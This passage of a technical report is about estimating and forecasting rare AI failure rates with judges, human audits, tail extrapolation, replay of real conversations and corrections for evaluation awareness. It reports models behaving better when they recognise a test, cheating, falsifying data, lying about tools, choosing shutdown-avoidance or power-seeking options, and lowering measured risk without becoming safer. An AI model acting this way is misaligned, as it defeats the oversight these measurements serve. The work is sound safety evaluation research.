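The most efficient use of human labels in the central example is to check the flagged responses. The judge flags only 1,090 of a million responses. People who read them all would confirm about 90 failures and discard the 1,000 false flags, without needing to know the judge's specificity. The count of 90 has a relative error of about 10%. People reading responses at random would need to label a million to get the same precision.

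This leaves the failures that the judge missed. To estimate them, testers can stratify the unflagged responses by the judge's score and have people read a random sample from each group. If group $h$ has $N_h$ responses, of which people read $m_h$ and find $k_h$ failures, the estimate for all $N$ responses is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\left(K + \sum_h \frac{N_h}{m_h}\,k_h\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of confirmed flags. Each failure in the sample stands for the $N_h/m_h$ responses it represents.

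Suppose people read 3,000 unflagged responses chosen at random and find no failures. The rule of three then puts an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of missed failures. In a million responses, that means up to about 1,000 missed failures, although the judge actually missed ten. The audit shows there are probably at least 70 failures, but it can't rule out about 1,100.

Even this weak bound requires random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes an audit's sampling error from what its labels establish on their own. After people have read 4,090 of a million responses, the labels alone do not rule out that all the other 995,910 are harmful.

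Grouping responses by score helps if the score is informative. Suppose 10,000 unflagged responses have middling scores and contain nine of the ten missed failures, while the other 989,000 have low scores and contain one. Reading 3,000 of the middling group would reveal about three failures, each representing 3.3. But reading 3,000 of the low-scoring group and finding no failures would still be consistent with up to about 990 failures there. If the reader found the one failure in that group, it would count as 330, much like a failure with a very large importance weight.

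Reading only the middling group would go against the standard survey rule, which sets the number of readings in each group in proportion to $N_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$, where $N_h$ is the group's size and $r_h$ is its failure rate. Here the rule assigns about three-quarters of the readings to the low-scoring group because that group is so large. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) derives a similar rule for combining human and judge labels. A judge's own difficulty ratings may not help much in forming the groups. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated almost every item as easy, and the correlation between their ratings and their errors was only 0.18 to 0.31.

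Dobi and colleagues use scores from a separate safety model to decide which items their judge should label. Each item's chance of selection rises with its score and its number of views, and a small minimum chance keeps every item eligible. At a fixed budget, this made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high. In a simulation, making selection proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but making it proportional to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few large weights dominated the estimate. They recommend having people check a random part of the same weighted sample, so that the judge's measured error rates apply to the content users see.

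Even an enriched sample can contain too few failures to measure sensitivity. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for human review of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Finding the target of 100 confirmed violations was difficult, and the sensitivity estimates had wide intervals.

The people reading responses also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the 1,000 false flags and wrongly reject 5% of the 90 real ones, they will report about 135 failures instead of 90. Having a second person read every confirmed flag would catch many of the wrong confirmations with little extra work. Misses are harder to prevent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people overlook more positives when positives are rare. If readers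 of unflagged responses catch only 70% of failures, finding none in 3,000 responses gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 700 instead of one in 1,000. Epping and Caplin suggest mixing in more known positives when giving labelers feedback, and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

### False flags when testers sample thousands of times

Repeated sampling gives the judge many chances to make a mistake on the same prompt. If it falsely flags one harmless response in 10,000, a prompt that never elicits harm still has a

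$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

chance of getting at least one flag in 10,000 responses. A false-flag rate of 1.35 in 10,000 would be enough to produce the 74.0% of requests for which Angell and colleagues counted a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B, even if the model had never failed. No published audit has measured the judge that precisely. But the judge can't have made false flags at that rate on every model. Only 17.9% of requests produced a flag for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-flag rate there was probably no higher than about two in 100,000, if false flags were spread evenly across requests.

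*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in programming, where imperfect tests check a model's code. The model solves easy tasks in a few attempts, and the remaining tasks are more likely to end in wrong code that passes the tests. So a first flag that appears only after thousands of responses to a prompt deserves particular suspicion. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that sampled most heavily had the highest success rate by the judge's count and the lowest after correction for false flags.

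Repeated sampling also reveals real failures. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that repeated sampling remained much more effective than single responses after correction for false flags, partly because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. At a false-flag rate of one in 10,000, requiring five flags in 10,000 responses would cut the share of harmless prompts counted as risky from 63% to 0.4%. But it would also exclude about 96% of prompts whose true chance of eliciting a harmful response is one in 10,000, so this rule is better for finding prompts that fail fairly often than for measuring rare failures.

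Importance sampling doesn't remove false flags either. The weighted estimates of Angell and colleagues include every response the judge flags, so they converge to the flagged rate. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a request once in a million times, and the less safe version does so half the time. A harmful response then has a weight of 0.000002, and a refusal about 2. If the judge flags one refusal in 10,000, the estimate converges to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the true rate.

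A typical run wouldn't show this. In 1,000 samples from the less safe version, about 500 are refusals, and the judge has only a 5% chance of flagging any of them. The other 95% of runs give an estimate close to the true rate. When a false flag occurs, the estimate jumps to about two in 1,000.

Comparing weighted estimates with ordinary sampling can't reveal the problem when the same judge labels both, as it did in the tests by Angell and colleagues. They acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could produce harm that a judge fails to notice. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids judge error in its experiments by choosing events that a program can check exactly, such as whether certain tokens appear, but most harmful behavior can't be defined that way. For such behavior, developers can have people read the flagged responses, starting with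 those that have the largest weights. In the example, one false flag accounts for more than 99.9% of the estimate, so reading that response would be enough to correct it.

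## Can thousands of test queries predict what billions will bring?

Predicting the number of failures across billions of queries involves two problems. The easier one is converting a known failure rate into an expected number of failures, which only requires multiplying the rate by the number of queries. The expected number has the same relative error as the rate. If a test puts the rate between 0.5 and 2 per million, 2.5 billion messages a day should produce between 1,250 and 5,000 failures. If a test finds no failures in 10,000 samples, the rule of three still allows for up to 750,000 failures a day at that volume.

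The harder problem is that billions of queries will include some that are riskier than any in the test. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including one from the riskiest 0.001%, but a billion queries will include about 10,000 of them, and a malicious user needs to find only one. These queries also affect the first problem, because they can cause most of the failures in ordinary traffic. When they do, a failure rate measured without them is too low.

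### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest deployment queries with what they call the Gumbel-tail method. It starts from the elicitation probability of each test query, which testers have to measure first, for example by sampling from a less safe version of the model. The method then has five steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 1.
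2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of $m$ queries, assume that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all queries would score above the $i$-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds:
$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$
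5. Convert this score back into a probability, $p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

(The formula for step 4 printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of $b$.)

Together, the last two steps imply that $-\ln p$ is proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the forecast is:

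| Share of queries that are riskier | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.8 | 45% |

For this line, $a$ is −5.68 and $b$ is −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

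If the line holds all the way, the behavior rate in this example is about 1.3 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries. A test of 1,000 queries contains about one query that risky. Averaging the elicitation probabilities in such a test would usually give a rate several times too low, even if the tester had measured each probability perfectly.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of random quantity, the highest of a large number of independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, after rescaling. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, $\ln S$ becomes a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues expect this type because of an analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably as developers add computing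 power. Trying more queries is also a search for a better result, so they suggest that the best result might improve in a similar way. The evidence for the method comes mainly from experiments, since the analogy doesn't prove that the line is straight.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their first experiments, on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They then tested two Claude models and their base models on 100 to 1,000 queries, and used the results to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Test and deployment queries came from the same pool, so the experiments don't cover deployments where the kinds of query differ from those tested.

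The second set concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, such as sales or medicine. Under each prompt, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions that offered one acceptable action and one that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability of choosing the misaligned option.

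As a baseline, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. They call this the log-normal method. Average errors, in orders of magnitude (so that 1 means a factor of ten), were:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
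| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better in every row, probably because the bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the riskiest ones. The Gumbel-tail method also improved much more than the baseline when given more test data. For worst-query risk in the misuse experiments, going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut its error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the baseline.

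An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts based on more test queries were more accurate. Jones and colleagues report that when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

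The small errors for misaligned actions are less impressive than they look, because the model has only two options. The highest probability among thousands of system prompts is therefore often large already, and a forecast can't exceed 100%. In cases where no test prompt had made the model favor the misaligned option, which is when a forecast is most useful, the Gumbel-tail method's average error was 14 percentage points instead of 5, compared with 18 for the baseline. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers combined answers to ten questions into one measure.

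For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts and 24% of the forecasts for individual misaligned actions. The log-normal method underestimated it in 72% of the misuse forecasts and roughly 90% of the misaligned-action forecasts. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk.

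The forecasts may be more useful for comparisons than as absolute figures. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

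### Fixed sentences and sampled responses

For most of the misuse forecasts, the researchers saved computation by measuring the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the answer, rather than the probability of any harmful response. This takes a single pass through the model. For the share of queries above a threshold, they used the probability of a key word, given the start of that sentence. A model could give the same information in other words, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the probability of a harmful response. Some of the probabilities in these experiments were below 10⁻³⁰. The tail of this substitute measure was fairly predictable, which is encouraging but doesn't settle whether the same is true of harmful responses.

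A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. For each substance, the researchers used 10,000 queries and sampled 100 responses to each from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 responses when fewer than ten queries had produced a failure. They counted any response containing the key word as harmful. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast results for at most 10,000. They left out substances for which an early test had found a query that worked more than half the time.

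The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, according to the main text (the appendix gives 0.12). Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. Among cases where the riskiest deployment query produced the misbehavior more than half the time but no test query did, 75% of forecasts correctly exceeded 50%.

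These failures were not very rare, since 100 responses can't measure a probability below 1%. Sampling noise can also create a false tail of high-risk queries. Suppose all 1,000 test queries have the same elicitation probability of 0.5%. With 100 responses to each, about 14 queries will show three or more failures by chance, so the ten that look riskiest will all seem to have probabilities of at least 3%. A line fitted to those ten would predict even riskier queries in deployment, although none exist. Testers can avoid this by sampling new responses to the top queries and estimating their probabilities from those responses alone.

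### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out mathematically why the forecast misses. They compare the forecast score with the highest score in deployment and split the difference into parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G + \text{a remainder}$$

$T$ is noise from the ranking of the test queries, $C$ comes from curvature in the tail, and $G$ comes from a rare kind of query that the test missed. The remainder is small only for some tail shapes.

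**Ranking noise.** The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as if one query in 1,001 were riskier. But the tester may have drawn an unusually risky or unusually safe query. In 90% of tests, the true share of riskier queries lies between about one in 330 and one in 20,000. These errors don't cancel out. They tend to make the fitted line too steep, so the forecast is too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. The bias grows with the length of the forecast. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so when they were longer.

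Schwarzer and Niekum's figures, applied to the earlier example, imply that the forecast is too high on average. If the tail exactly follows the line in the table and the test has 1,000 queries, the average forecast score for the one-in-100,000 query corresponds to a probability of 5.9%, but the true probability is 1.7%. Assigning slightly different shares to the top ten queries in step 2 can remove this bias, but not the random variation from one test to the next.

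**Curvature.** The tail may bend away from the line, making the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, or too low if they rise faster. For example, a bell curve through the same two measured points as in the table gives 0.7% instead of 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query, and 14% instead of 45% for the one-in-a-billion query. Two points can't distinguish a bell curve from a straight line, and ten noisy ones rarely will.

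**A test can miss a rare kind of query.** Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that elicits the misbehavior half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including no such query, in which case the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries would still be an elicitation probability of around 1.7%. But 100,000 queries will include about five that use the trick, so the riskiest query in deployment will almost certainly have an elicitation probability of at least 50%. This error always makes the forecast too low, and no analysis of the 1,000 test scores can reveal it. The same problem arises when a proposal distribution misses one kind of failure.

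Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

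Forecasts of other scores on WildChat had different errors. An earlier version of the paper forecasts from 5,000 prompts to 50,000 for several scores, including response length and toxicity. Depending on the score, the average error ranged from 0.66 units too low to 2.46 units too high, where one unit is the rise in the score when queries become 2.7 times rarer. Ranking noise alone would make every forecast 0.79 units too high. The earlier version suggests that some overestimates came from scores with a ceiling, where the tail flattens while the forecast line keeps rising. A developer therefore can't measure the error on one behavior and apply the same correction to another.

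### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Since curvature and hidden kinds of failure depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", made a forecast from the test, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

Without restrictions, this training can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one run, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

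Their main language-model experiment was a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the original forecast was typically too low. On passwords not used in training, the new training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. The new training and ordinary safety training both cut the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude.

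The researchers also trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent to do the task better reduced it by about as much. With a correction to the forecast, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for the task training.

Much of the gain in the password game may have come from squeezing the riskiest prompts closer together, which shrinks any forecast error without straightening the tail. In a follow-up on a harder version of the game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after the researchers adjusted for the squeezing, the forecast had become about five times worse. They consider the squeezing a real improvement in the forecast but a large change to the model, and they caution that there is no single correct way to adjust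 for it.

A gentler version of the training limits both the squeezing and other changes to the model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets. Most of the password-game gain and all of the WildChat gain remained after the adjustment. But reducing the squared error by a factor of 3.2 makes the typical error only 1.8 times smaller.

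The score covered only the first word, or part of a word, of each response, so a model could also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer responses from a larger model. Of these, 388 leaked the password before training and none did after.

This approach still requires large tests, because the training needs scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests of similar tasks. To make a single forecast covering billions of queries, the developer would first have to score billions of training queries.

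### Forecasting without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from estimated probabilities of harmful responses, instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The researchers applied this to their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They used about 2,300 to predict the worst of the rest, and the predictions were close.

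This was an easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set and consisted almost entirely of new wordings of requests already in the test set, so the result is weak evidence about new requests. The elicitation probabilities in both sets also came from the same steered sampling and judge, so a mistake shared by both sets wouldn't show up as a forecast error.

The formula can't predict anything riskier than the riskiest test query. If none of 2,300 test queries exceeds a threshold, $F$ is 1, and the forecast is zero however many queries follow. But by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed the threshold. If 0.13% did, the chance of at least one among 5,000 new queries would be 99.9%. The Gumbel-tail method allows for riskier queries, but only by assuming a straight line.

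Another method assumes a shape for the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, and distinguishes an attacker who tries a new harmful request each time from one who keeps attacking the same request. For example, if the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 199.8, the average success rate is one in 1,000. A thousand attempts on different requests then have a 63% chance of at least one success, while a thousand on a single random request have only a 30% chance, because most requests are almost never answered. But as with the log-normal method, the common queries largely determine the fitted curve, so it can be badly wrong about the rarest ones.

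### From a thousandfold to a millionfold

In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, and many were only 10 to 100 times as large. The largest, with 500,000 queries, reused queries from a pool of 100,000, so they couldn't contain any kinds of risky query beyond those in the pool. A billion deployment queries is a million times as many as 1,000 test queries. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching this scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In the example, however, the measurements cover one factor of ten, and the line has to be extended by six.

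Their method doesn't provide an error range, which they list as future work. A rough range is easy to calculate if the tail is perfectly straight. Ten top scores have nine gaps between them, and even the best use of those gaps gives the slope of the tail with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{9}$, or one-third. Holding the one-in-1,000 query at one in 10,000 and changing how fast the scores rise by a third in each direction gives:

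| Share of queries that are riskier | Rise a third slower | Central forecast | Rise a third faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 1 in a billion | 16% | 45% | 70% |

This is only one standard error, and it leaves out curvature and the uncertainty about the starting point. Fitting the line to the top 100 scores instead of the top ten would cut the error in the slope to about 10%, but those scores cover a longer stretch of the tail, so any curvature would distort the forecast more. Testers can check for curvature by fitting the line to different numbers of scores. If the forecast changes steadily as they add more, the tail is probably curved.

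None of these ranges accounts for kinds of queries missing from the test. A kind that never appears in 1,000 test queries could still make up 0.3% of traffic, or 7.5 million of 2.5 billion daily messages. Extrapolation reduces the testing needed only when the riskiest deployment queries continue a trend already visible in the test.

A developer with many scored queries can test the forecasting method before relying on it. With 100,000 queries, for example, the developer can draw many random subsets of 1,000, use each to forecast the score of the riskiest query in the full set, and count how often the forecast is too low. Good results would support a forecast from all 100,000 queries to ten million more than a forecast to ten billion, because the test also covered a hundredfold increase.

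Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure after release. The highest elicitation probability so far shows how close the model has come to a failure, and developers can refit the line as new queries arrive. This shortens the extrapolation, because a forecast for the next day's queries can use all the earlier ones. Estimating elicitation probabilities for every live query would take a lot of compute, so developers would need a way to pick out the queries most likely to be risky using much less.

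## What if deployment differs from the test?

All the methods so far assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. But people may use a new model differently, which can change its behavior rate even if the model itself stays the same. As in stratified sampling, the behavior rate is a weighted sum over kinds of query, where $W_h$ is the share of queries of kind $h$ and $R_h$ is the failure rate on them:

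$$R = \sum_h W_h R_h$$

Suppose a model complies with one in 1,000 requests to write malicious software, and misbehaves on one in a million other messages. If such requests make up 0.1% of traffic, they contribute one failure per million messages, and the overall rate is about two per million. If their share grows to 1%, perhaps because a new coding tool attracts different users, they contribute ten failures per million, and the overall rate rises to about 11 per million. Even if the model hadn't changed, failures at 2.5 billion messages a day would rise from about 5,000 to 27,500 a day.

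### Reweighting, and the kinds nobody tested

A developer who knows the new shares can put them into the formula in place of the old ones. The developer also needs the failure rate for each kind of query, which an ordinary test may not reveal. A random test of 100,000 queries would include only about 100 requests for malicious software, and there is a 90% chance that the model refuses them all. If it does, the failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. At the new share of 1%, that would allow up to 300 failures per million queries, when the true figure is ten. The developer can narrow this range by testing many more queries of the kind that is growing.

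Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each kind of query stays the same. It won't if the new users write more skillful requests. Dividing queries into narrower kinds makes the assumption safer but leaves fewer test queries in each.

Reweighting can't help with a kind of query that never appeared in the test, because we have no failure rate for it. If untested kinds make up 0.1% of deployment queries, they could add anything from zero to 1,000 failures per million queries.

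Testers can at least estimate how common unseen kinds are. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. If $f_1$ kinds appear exactly once among $n$ test queries, then

$$\Pr[\text{next query is of an unseen kind}] \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can compare each test query with all the others. A query is the only one of its kind exactly when that kind appears once in the test, so $f_1/n$ is the share of test queries that would have been new to a tester who had seen all the others.

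If 200 kinds of query each appear exactly once in a test of 100,000 queries, about 0.2% of future queries will be of kinds the test missed, or five million of 2.5 billion daily messages. This estimate doesn't measure how often the model will fail on them. If it fails once in a million times, they add five failures a day, and if it always fails, they add five million. The 200 queries that appeared once are some evidence of the failure rate, since their kinds are also rare. But even if the model failed on none of them, it could still fail on up to 1.5% of queries of unseen kinds. That would be 30 failures per million queries overall, the same bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 queries with no failures.

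The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how testers define a kind of query. If they count every distinct wording as its own kind, almost every query is new, but if they sort queries into ten broad topics, none are. The estimate assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't account for queries that become possible only when a developer adds a feature.

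### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get a realistic mix of queries is to take them from real users. OpenAI published work on such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed this into a forecasting method in 2026. They choose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next response. Their forecast is the share of these responses that a judge flags. After release, they apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

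They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviors, and fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Some of the results, per 100,000 responses, were:

| Behavior | Rate for previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
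|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was that calculator hacking would become much rarer, when in fact it tripled. Rare behaviors are also hard to forecast because few examples turn up. If the forecast for extremist content used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it rests on about two flagged responses.

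A simple alternative to replaying conversations is to assume that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted rates more accurately than this assumption for only 11 of 20 behaviors and was no better overall. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers care most about large changes, but they can't know in advance which rates will change.

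Replay predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 large changes in forbidden content over the three releases, replay got the direction right in 12 and the usual test in seven.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in what users asked. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between these two simulations comes from the conversations, while any difference between the first simulation and GPT-5.4's real behavior comes from the simulated environment. The conversations contributed less to the error than the environment did, and with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring about ordinary changes in use over a few months,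 but the researchers warn that it doesn't show the method would work after a major change in what a model can do.

Outside testers don't have access to recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. OpenAI says WildChat may be unrepresentative because people who volunteered their conversations may have avoided sensitive subjects, and because the ways people use AI have changed since.

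Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitating model the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

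OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, uses this method on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of them, or about one in 1,600, for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. With so few flags, the 95% interval runs from about four to nine per 10,000, even if the tasks are independent and the monitor makes no mistakes. None of the 54,218 tasks reached the highest severity level, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about one in 18,000. OpenAI says these figures are more informative about use within the company than about use by customers, whose tasks differ.

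### New kinds of misbehavior

Replay can also reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to look for. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new type would have to be for them to expect to find it. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their automated audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. To keep the chance of missing any type below 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A type that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In a sample of 700,000 responses, an average of 20 appearances corresponds to a rate of one in 35,000.

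The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations. But a type just below the detection threshold would still occur about 70,000 times in a day's 2.5 billion messages. The assumption that the audit notices everything that appears ten times also has little support. The evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behavior was fairly common.

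### When the model recognizes a test

Even a test with the right mix of queries can give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. This is called evaluation awareness. Suppose that the model recognizes a share $a$ of test queries as tests, never mistakes real use for a test, and is equally likely to recognize dangerous and harmless queries. Then

$$R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{deployment}} = a\,(R_{\text{aware}} - R_{\text{unaware}})$$

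The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. A larger test narrows the confidence interval, but around the wrong rate.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the difference directly for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one test that offered the model a tempting way to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If a model always recognized the test and behaved like Fable 5.2 with the added line, 100 runs would give an estimate of around 7% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A million runs would reduce the standard error to 0.03 points, but the estimate would still be about 7% instead of 34%. peralice describes the work, which covers a single environment,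 as very tentative.

Models often recognize traditional tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real conversations therefore largely avoided this problem for that model.

It may work less well for newer models. In the coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. If evaluation awareness prevented all misbehavior in that 9.6% of runs, and the model would otherwise have misbehaved in them as often as in the rest, the true rate would be only about 11% higher than the measured one.

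The bias can be much larger, even when overall awareness is low, if the model recognizes tests mainly in the cases where it would otherwise misbehave. Suppose only 1% of tasks tempt a model to misbehave, and it recognizes 90% of those, and no others, as tests and behaves well. Awareness then appears in only 0.9% of all tasks, yet the measured rate of misbehavior is a tenth of the true one. A model can also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so checking that reasoning can underestimate awareness.

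Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how much it reasoned. In one environment, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this much awareness and only three days of testing.

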